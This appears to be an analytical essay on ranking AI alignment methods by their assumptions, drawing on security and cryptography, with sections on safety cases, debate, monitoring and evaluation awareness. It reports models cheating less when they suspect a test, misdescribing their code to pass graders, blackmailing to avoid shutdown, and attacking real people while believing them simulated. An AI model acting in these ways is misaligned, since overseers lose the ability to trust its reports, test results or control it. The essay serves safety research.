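Howard and colleagues warned against ranking Windows and Linux by their attack-surface scores, and alignment methods have less in common than those two systems. Training on people's ratings is meant to make a model helpful and honest. Monitoring is meant to catch the model when it fails to be helpful or honest, and debate is meant to get true answers to questions the judge couldn't settle alone. If debate needs five assumptions and monitoring needs three, the lower count doesn't show that monitoring is better at getting those answers.

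Threats also differ, and a harder threat can add assumptions to the same method. Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular ones. A few hundred varied tests could be good evidence against the pervasive kind, but ruling out the context-dependent kind with the same tests also requires assuming that they included the situations in which it would appear.

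Two versions of one method, like two releases of one web server, come closest to a fair comparison. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes monitors that use one language model to review another's actions, reasoning text, or both. An engineer could run a monitor with and without the reasoning text, on the same model and tasks. If the version that sees only actions catches as much, it is the better choice, because it works even if the reasoning text is misleading.

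### Eight claims or fourteen

Anthropic's argument that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment has eight numbered claims. The company gives evidence for the claims but can't prove them, so they are close to assumptions. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that people rely on. Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

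More of the argument depends on Claim 1 than on Claim 8. Anthropic has not observed severe hidden misalignment and treats this as evidence that there is none, which is reasonable only if the models could not have hidden it. Several later claims therefore lose much of their support if Claim 1 is false. A false Claim 8 would add a danger but would not affect the reasoning about misalignment that arises on its own.

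The total also depends on how finely the claims are divided. Claims 3 and 5 each have four numbered subclaims, so a reader who counted the subclaims instead of those two claims would get fourteen. Programmers can also spread the same code over more or fewer lines, but shared habits and formatting tools keep the differences small, while nothing similar limits how finely someone can divide a claim.

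### Nobody can check that the list is complete

For most of seL4's C code, the proof fails if a function is neither proved nor covered by an explicit assumption. Anthropic has to assume comparable coverage. Its Claim 7 is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the eight routes to catastrophe in its report cover the important ones. They include a model sabotaging safety research, hiding backdoors in code, and copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic deserves credit for stating this assumption openly, but the support for it is essentially that people thought hard and found no other serious routes, and no tool will report an error if they missed one.

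People may also forget ordinary assumptions that seem too obvious to write down, such as that a classifier is switched on where they think it is. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, mentions a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of the company's classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. The discovery led Anthropic to give a worse rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons.

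### Assumptions that expire

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed Anthropic's misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

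The review was relatively light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during its review.

One advantage of the assumption "the model isn't capable enough" is that people can test it more directly than they can test what a model is trying to do. It is also short, so it would add little to any count of assumptions, even though it will stop being true as models improve.

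METR's reviews of a different risk, that models might automate research and development, show how fast this can happen. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it found the company's own evidence inadequate and relied instead on other evidence that the model could not do such work in key fields. Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the company's models as of 15 July. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

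People may not notice when such an assumption stops being true. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to the blog post on Anthropic's report, the company's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to reveal further progress. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. A proof about seL4 also stops applying when somebody edits the kernel, but the developers can find out by rerunning the prover.

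The ranking of two methods can reverse if an assumption becomes less likely to hold over time. Suppose method A assumes only that the model can't plan a complicated attack, which is 99% likely for this year's model and 70% likely for next year's. Method B assumes that a monitor and a sandbox both work, each with an independent probability of 95% in both years, so B's assumptions all hold with a probability of about 90%. A is the better choice this year and B is better next year, but counting assumptions ranks A first in both years because A has one and B has two.

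### Models that recognise a test

Counting the lines of a kernel doesn't change the code, but AI models often recognise when they are being tested. In tests covered by AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

This figure alone doesn't show that the test results were wrong. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same whether or not the model believes it is being tested. A model could suspect a test every time and still give sound results if its suspicion didn't change its behaviour.

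Anthropic has some evidence that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its behaviour. Its investigators analysed the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during automated behaviour tests, and a judge rated each transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about which way the choices changed or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

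*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that does measure a change. The task was a honeypot, meaning its designers had built in a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with an extra line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
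| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The older model cheated more than seven times as often as the newer one with the line, but less than twice as often without it. Anyone comparing the two models in an obvious test would greatly overestimate the improvement.

peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the table covers only one task and one added sentence. But another observation points the same way. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a whole set of honeypots, while the next-best model, Opus 5.5, did so in about 30%. When peralice tried Fable 5.2 on a flawed task from a public coding benchmark, which nobody had built as a trap, it cheated there too. The author's impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

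A model's belief that a situation isn't real can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at AISI, an earlier model called Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the victims rely on. Its targets were real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

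A model can therefore look safer than it is if it behaves well because it suspects a test. It might also look more dangerous than it is if it does things it would not do in reality because it thinks it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since Mythos 5 was wrong about what was real.

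Monitoring a model during actual use avoids some of these problems, because people see what it does when the consequences are real. But this depends on the model remaining easy to monitor, and Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make monitoring easy are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### One strong safeguard or two weak ones

Even if alignment methods met all six conditions, a simple count would still mislead when safeguards back each other up. Suppose one design has a single safeguard that fails 10% of the time, and another has two safeguards that each fail 20% of the time, either of which is enough to prevent harm. If the two fail independently, both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The second design fails less than half as often as the first, but a count would rank it lower because it has twice as many safeguards that can fail.

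The advantage depends on the failures being independent. Suppose a common cause has an 8% chance of disabling both safeguards, and otherwise each has an independent 13% chance of failing. Each safeguard still fails 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.13 ≈ 20% of the time, so testing them one at a time would show no difference. But they now fail together 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.13² ≈ 9.6% of the time.

| Design | Chance of harm |
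|---|---|
| One safeguard that fails 10% of the time | 10% |
| Two that fail 20% of the time, both needed, independent | 36% |
| Two that fail 20% of the time, either enough, independent | 4% |
| Two that fail 20% of the time, either enough, 8% common cause | 9.6% |
| Three that fail 20% of the time, any one enough, 8% common cause | 8.2% |

A third safeguard barely helps, because adding more safeguards cannot bring the total chance of failure below 8%. Yudkowsky's seven keys have the same problem. If the common cause had a probability above about 8.6% and each safeguard still failed 20% of the time, the single safeguard would be the better choice.

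The 36% in the table is for a design that needs both safeguards to work. For example, a monitor may be useful only if somebody responds to its alarms. The same two components therefore give a chance of harm anywhere from 4% to 36%, depending on how they are combined. To rank designs, people need to know whether each safeguard is essential or a backup, and what could disable several at once, but a count includes neither piece of information.

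Strong covert capabilities would be a common cause of this kind. A model that could deliberately mislead its overseers might defeat three safeguards by passing its tests, producing harmless-looking reasoning and getting past the monitor that reads it. Adding a sandbox that works whatever the model is trying to do would probably help more than adding a fourth check that the same ability could defeat.

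### Is machine learning too unlike computer security?

Some researchers think we should not apply lessons from computer security to AI at all. In a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, Quintin Pope argued that machine learning differs so much from fields like security and rocketry that intuitions from those fields are unreliable guides to it. People who share this view often point to how forgiving machine learning is. Developers can usually double a model's size or its training data and get something that still works, while a rocket would explode if its engineers doubled the size of its fuel tanks. Later that year, Pope and Nora Belrose argued that AI systems should be easier to control than people or animals, because developers can see and change everything inside them.

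One reply is that the rocket comparison was always about alignment, not capability. A rocket also misses the moon if somebody doubles one of the numbers used to steer it. Coral's argument about search suggests a more general reply. Nobody doubles the data in order to break the system, and a system can survive almost every change of that kind and still have rare failures that a search would find.

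Search also changes the arithmetic of the two independent safeguards. They both fail in 4% of situations, so the chance of harm is 4% if the system meets one situation at random. A system that can try 100 different situations has a 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98% chance of finding one where both fail. It doesn't have to be hostile, only to be looking for something that those situations happen to provide, such as a higher score. (If people notice the first failed attempt and stop the system, the chance goes back to 4%, so good monitoring is worth more against a system that searches.)

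There is fairly good evidence that real AI systems search like this for flaws in grading. In the runs where Fable 5.2 had cheated, peralice found that the model's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from its code, and the differences affected what the code did. The descriptions were convincing enough that peralice at first thought the grader had a bug. Training that rewards high scores would be enough to explain this, even if the model wasn't hostile. But these flaws were not rare, and such cases don't show that models search for ways to defeat all their safeguards at once.

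Critics can also point out that people often succeed by correcting problems as they appear. PayPal did not expect to deal with fraud, and it succeeded largely because it got good at fighting it. Developers can likewise use training to correct many mistakes once they see them. But PayPal could see the money it was losing and could survive the losses. The hopeful case for AI therefore depends on the last two conditions in the list: tests have to show how a model behaves when nobody is testing it, and its capabilities can't grow so quickly that the first serious failure is a catastrophe. The results on evaluation awareness and METR's reviews make both conditions doubtful, though far from hopeless. Looking inside models helps, and it gave Anthropic its 43% figure, but so far it has shown that test awareness affects a model's choices without showing how.

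The case for learning from security requires only a system that searches well enough to find rare failures, and it becomes stronger as models improve. It does not depend on boundaries, equal units or a complete list. It is a good reason to distrust a safeguard that has merely passed many tests, and to look for common causes of failure, but it doesn't justify using security's metrics or make a list of eight claims comparable with a list of five.

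Pope's objection does count against the metrics. If a trained network, unlike a program, has no separately trusted parts and no natural units, then we can't count its assumptions the way we count lines of code. One can accept this and still think that a capable optimizer would find the cases where a safeguard fails.

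## What happens when alignment methods are ranked by what they assume?

The ranking depends mostly on the scoring rule. For three methods whose developers have documented their methods' requirements or shortcomings, a raw count of assumptions and a weighted sum give different rankings, and changing one weight moves a method from first place to last. Set inclusion needs no weights, but it can't rank any two of the three methods against each other.

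### Debate between AI systems

A safety case is a written argument that a particular system is safe for a particular use. The UK's AI Security Institute has sketched one for an AI agent that learns through debate (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*). The hypothetical agent is somewhat better than people at AI research and works inside an AI company. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

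People can't reliably judge such an agent's work directly, so its developers train it through debate, a game between two models. One model breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A simulation of human judges settles the smallest questions. The rules should make honesty the best strategy for both players. After training, the agent works on one question at a time in an offline datacentre, perhaps for 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Debate training continues during use to keep the agent's behaviour from drifting.

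The argument allows the agent to make some mistakes, as long as the error rate is too low for sabotage to succeed. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of being bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. If instead one run in a thousand consisted entirely of bad actions and the rest contained none, the average error rate would be the same, but the chance of sabotage would be one in a thousand. The argument therefore also depends on how errors cluster.

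Buhl and colleagues name four main assumptions:

| Assumption | Their view of it |
|---|---|
| Low stakes: a few bad actions can't do unacceptable harm | Plausible in this setting, but probably not for the most dangerous superhuman systems |
| Exploration guarantees: the models aren't missing highly rewarded strategies, for instance by avoiding them so that training won't reinforce them | Nobody knows how to get robust guarantees yet |
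| No obfuscated arguments: a debater can't win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find | A new debate protocol probably achieves this |
| Good human input: human judgements, or simulations of them, reward correct answers reliably enough | One of the hardest parts |

The new protocol also needs "stability", meaning that small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the answer. Without stability the protocol returns no answer, so instability makes it less useful but not less safe.

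The same paper sums up the argument as four claims, which don't match the four assumptions one to one. Breaking those claims down until each needs direct evidence gives at least 17 claims. One of them is that exploration hacking, where a model deliberately avoids rewarded strategies, is the main way training could fail. Buhl and colleagues call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank. They don't think anyone can make a strong argument from the sketch with current techniques.

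### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without having to observe a case first. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. ARC hopes to calculate the failure rate from the model's weights, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

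This requires an estimator that never assumes unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writing in a personal capacity gives an example from number theory. Suppose you check 1,000 random numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 52% for the whole range. ARC's kind of estimator presumes at the start that the share is half and that the result for one number is no evidence about any other. The 1,000 results therefore change the estimate only for the numbers checked, which moves the overall estimate to about 50.000002%.

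Such an estimator can be badly wrong if its presumptions are. ARC's hope is that whenever one fails, there is some structure behind the failure that people can identify and give to the estimator as advice. The researcher lists what the whole plan needs:

| Ingredient | Progress, in the researcher's view |
|---|---|
| Estimators for many kinds of computation | For one simple type of network, an estimator beats sampling on average over random weights |
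| Tools to identify structure as training adds it to the weights, and to turn it into advice | ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind |
| A way to deal with real-world inputs | Little concrete work, but the problem is now a series of well-defined questions |
| Something to align to: a mathematical function that scores outputs | The most neglected part |
| Optional: anomaly detection, which tells whether an output looks good for the right reasons | Apparently nobody at ARC can say how it would work |

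ARC still has to build these things, so anyone who relies on the plan has to assume that ARC can build them and that they will work. The list also leaves out a premise that the researcher states elsewhere. Training may have shaped a model to fool people, but nothing has shaped nature to do so, which is why ARC is willing to learn about real-world inputs by sampling. The premise seems right for ordinary homework questions, but some users write inputs specifically to make a model misbehave.

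### Training on reasons

Anthropic's approach is much closer to current practice. In fictional tests, its earlier models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training this out. Their measure was the average rate of misbehaviour in three honeypots, where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The results for Claude Sonnet 4 were:

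| Extra training data | Amount (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Resisting temptations similar to the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of data, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the data with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the most impressive because its training data was quite unlike the tests. In that data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so the improvement must have carried over to a different kind of situation. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

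They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

Kutasov and colleagues don't list assumptions, but they discuss limitations under five headings. The headings in this table follow theirs, while the second column is an interpretation:

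| Limitation | What somebody relying on the method must assume |
|---|---|
| Only part of the solution | Rewards in the rest of training don't encourage bad behaviour |
| Evaluation coverage | The model also behaves well in situations that the tests leave out |
| Generalisation across scales and architectures | The method will keep working on more capable models |
| Understanding | The method will work in new settings, although nobody fully knows why it works |
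| Lab-specific factors | The results carry over to other developers |

Anthropic doesn't need the last assumption for its own models, so the list has five items for everyone else and four for Anthropic.

### A count and a weighted sum

For an outside developer, debate and ARC's plan tie in a plain count, with four assumptions each if we leave out stability and anomaly detection. Training on reasons comes last with five.

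A weighted sum can use Howard's scale for Windows, where each item scores between 0.1 and 1.0. For alignment methods, 0.1 means an assumption has good support and 1.0 means nobody knows how to satisfy it. The weights below follow the order of the items in the lists above. They are illustrative, and none of the researchers chose them.

| Method | Count | Weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasons | 5 | 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 | 2.2 |
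| Debate | 4 | 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.7 | 2.5 |
| ARC's plan | 4 | 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.8 | 2.6 |

Training on reasons now comes first, partly because evaluation coverage has a weight of only 0.4. The advice data can be used to defend that figure, since they improved behaviour in situations unlike the training. But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote this seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results. Someone who finds Lindsey's assessment more convincing might raise the weight to 0.9, which would increase the sum for training on reasons to 2.7 and move the method from first place to last.

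Kutasov and colleagues' own results support both views. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the tests brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had trained on beforehand. Examples of good behaviour alone therefore don't determine what a model learns from them.

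Even random weights would often reverse a ranking by number of assumptions. With every weight drawn at random between 0.1 and 1.0, a list of five assumptions would have a lower sum than a list of four about a quarter of the time.

Adding the weights is also a strange way to treat assumptions that an argument needs all of. Ten assumptions at 0.1 have the same sum as one at 1.0. Suppose we read each weight as an independent chance that the assumption is false. The ten then have a 35% chance of all being true, while the single assumption has no chance at all. Multiplying the chances in this way, the three methods come out as follows:

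| Method | Chance that all assumptions hold | With evaluation coverage at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on reasons | 3.9% | 0.65% |
| Debate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| ARC's plan | 0.6% | 0.6% |

With the higher weight for coverage, training on reasons is now second, although the sum put it last. People could agree on every weight and still disagree about the order because they combine the weights differently. (The percentages themselves mean very little, since the weights weren't meant as probabilities.)

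The three methods don't promise the same thing either. Kutasov and colleagues report less misbehaviour in tests and say explicitly that this is no guarantee of safety. ARC wants to align a powerful AI system. A less ambitious claim usually needs fewer assumptions, so either kind of score rewards modesty. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* avoids this by considering four questions separately:

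- Is the training objective a good one?
- Does the model actually pursue it?
- Can developers afford the training?
- Is the resulting system useful enough?

If alignment methods were ranked by how few assumptions they need, doing nothing would come first. The overview treats doing nothing as unacceptable even though it poses no direct danger, because somebody else may build an unsafe system anyway.

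### When one list contains the other

Set inclusion avoids these arguments about weights, and it can rank two versions of debate. The protocol in Buhl and colleagues' sketch needs the four main assumptions and stability to answer most questions correctly. Buhl and colleagues hope that future work will remove the need for stability. A protocol that did the same job with only the four main assumptions would rank higher by this criterion.

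ARC's plan, debate and training on reasons can't be ordered this way, because none of their lists of assumptions contains another. For example, debate needs people to judge small questions well, while ARC's plan needs a mathematical function to align to.

Two versions of the same method can also be impossible to rank. In a high-stakes setting, a few mistakes could be disastrous, so debate has to work without the low-stakes assumption. Continued training can't correct mistakes in time, so the developers need some other assurance that the agent won't behave well in training and badly afterwards. The new argument drops one assumption and adds another, much as hashing a password file replaced the assumption that nobody can read the file with the assumption that nobody can reverse the hash.

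Two of the proposals in the overview show the same problem. Both train a model to imitate a person who can consult the model itself, and they differ only in how they guard against deception. With intermittent oversight, people inspect the model from time to time, so they must be able to catch a model that is already deceptive and may be hiding it. With relaxed adversarial training, the model learns throughout training to avoid the inspector's warnings. This may prevent deception from developing, but people have to assume that the model isn't just learning to look harmless.

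Anomaly detection in ARC's list is harder to rank. Removing it shortens the list, so the plan without it seems to rank higher by set inclusion. That ranking is correct if the argument would fail whenever anomaly detection failed. But if anomaly detection is a backup, the argument doesn't assume that it works, and adding it could make the system safer.

### Comparing assumptions by what they imply

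Cryptographers have a more general way to compare assumptions. They usually can't prove outright that a scheme is secure, so they prove that anyone who could break it could also solve some mathematical problem, and then assume that the problem is too hard to solve. If assumption A implies assumption B, then A is the stronger assumption. A scheme that needs only B is safer to rely on than one that needs A, because B is true whenever A is and may still be true if A is false.

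For example, some schemes publish the values gᵃ and gᵇ, calculated in a suitable mathematical group, and keep a and b secret. Anyone who could find a from gᵃ could also compute gᵃᵇ, by raising gᵇ to the power a. So if computing gᵃᵇ from the published values is infeasible, finding a must be infeasible too. Assuming that gᵃᵇ is infeasible to compute is therefore the stronger assumption, and a scheme that only needs a to be infeasible to find has fewer ways to fail.

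Ranking lists of assumptions by set inclusion is a special case of ranking them by logical strength, because five assumptions together imply any four of them. But logical strength can also order two lists that have no items in common, and it doesn't depend on how finely people divide their claims. Splitting a claim into four parts makes a list longer but no stronger if the parts together are equivalent to the original claim.

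Knowing that one assumption implies another doesn't show whether either is reasonable. Moni Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) therefore classifies assumptions by how easily somebody could show that they are false. The best kind comes with a public challenge that people could solve if the assumption were false, with solutions that are easy to check. Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai's *Cryptographic Assumptions* (2016) criticizes many newer assumptions as complicated and hard to separate from the schemes that use them, and calls for assumptions that are independent of any particular scheme. Coral makes a similar point when she rejects Amber's assumption that the login system keeps attackers out.

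### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

An event in October 2026 showed both the value and the limits of ordering assumptions this way. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition on a list is met. Each condition requires at least one of three things to hold, such as "x is true, y is false or z is true". Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. ETH was the assumption that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, meaning that, for some fixed c above 0, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps.

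A stronger version, SETH, covers puzzles with k alternatives in each condition. It is the hypothesis that for every ε > 0, there is some k for which no algorithm can solve these puzzles in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. SETH implies ETH, so if ETH is false, SETH is too.

OpenAI's AI found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which refutes both. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model found. Both companies also produced Lean proofs.

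Many results had depended on ETH or SETH. Lance Fortnow gives examples in the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). One concerns finding k people in a network of n who all know each other. The obvious method checks every group of k, which takes about nᵏ steps, and ETH implied that no method could do much better for large k. SETH implied that no method for finding two lists of numbers that are perpendicular in the geometric sense could do substantially better than comparing every pair.

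These conclusions may still be true, but they have lost their support. Relying on the weaker assumption, ETH, was sensible because results that needed only ETH would have survived if SETH alone had fallen. But ETH fell too, so this didn't help. Ranking two assumptions by logical strength shows which is safer, but not whether either is safe enough.

A failure in one problem also affects another only if the two are connected closely enough. According to Fortnow, the new 3-SAT algorithm brings no improvement for the travelling salesman problem. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears.

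The practical consequences may be smaller still. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a puzzle. ETH was about what happens as n grows without limit, so it could be false without making any real puzzle easier. Somebody who relied on ETH but only needed 3-SAT to be hard for puzzles with a million variables had assumed more than necessary, and this refutation doesn't affect the narrower assumption.

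### HAWK and two years of review

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. It had survived two years of expert review, although nobody had deployed it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. At a strength of 128 bits, for example, this reduces the work of an attack from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack with one researcher, in 60 hours and for about $100,000. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's report.

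Somebody scoring HAWK's assumptions a month earlier could reasonably have given them low weights because of the two years of review. ETH had a longer record, since Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had introduced it in 1999. Such a record is mainly evidence about the kind of search people have done so far. A much more capable searcher can find what they missed, and most alignment assumptions have had far less scrutiny than HAWK's assumptions or ETH.

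A ranking of methods therefore needs regular revision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly criticizes alignment safety cases because they tend to justify a system after developers have built it. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism, since Buhl and colleagues wrote it before anyone had built the system and used it to decide what research to do next.

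### Which alignment assumptions can be ordered?

A few alignment methods can be ranked by what they assume. Exploration hacking is one form of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions, so a model that isn't scheming isn't exploration hacking either. A safety argument that assumes only that the model isn't exploration hacking is therefore safer to rely on than an otherwise identical argument that assumes it isn't scheming at all.

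Buhl and colleagues come close to using this narrower assumption, and see it as an advantage that they don't have to define scheming. But they ask for a guarantee that the models aren't missing out on substantial reward from untried strategies. This doesn't follow from the absence of scheming, because training can also get stuck by accident. The small change of wording breaks the implication. In cryptography, a proof would reveal this, but most alignment assumptions are in ordinary language, so people have to notice it themselves.

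A weaker assumption is also no use if the argument needs the stronger one. Assuming that an estimator works on average over random neural networks is weaker than assuming that it works for every network, and ARC has average-case results of this kind for simple networks. But a trained model is very far from a random network, and an argument about its safety needs the estimator to work for that model. ARC hopes that advice about the model's structure will make this possible.

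Weakening one assumption sometimes requires adding another. "The agent makes mistakes in at most 0.1% of its actions" is a much weaker assumption than "the agent never makes a mistake". The argument for debate needs only the weaker assumption, but it also needs the low-stakes setting, which would be unnecessary if the agent were perfect. Neither set of assumptions implies the other, so the two arguments can't be ranked overall.

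Naor asks how somebody would find out that an assumption is false. That question is probably more useful for alignment than the ordering itself. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judgement on mathematics questions with known answers, though people may do worse on questions whose answers nobody can check. Exploration hacking is harder to test for, because a model that avoids a strategy leaves no example of it. One proposal is to create models that do this on purpose and see whether the tests detect them.

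Goldwasser and Kalai's preference for independent assumptions also applies to alignment methods. The assumption that people can judge short research claims correctly is about people, so researchers can study it without building any particular debate system. Other methods that rely on human judgement need a similar assumption. An assumption shared by many methods is likely to get more scrutiny than one used by only one, but if it is false, all of those methods lose their support, as the results that depended on ETH did.
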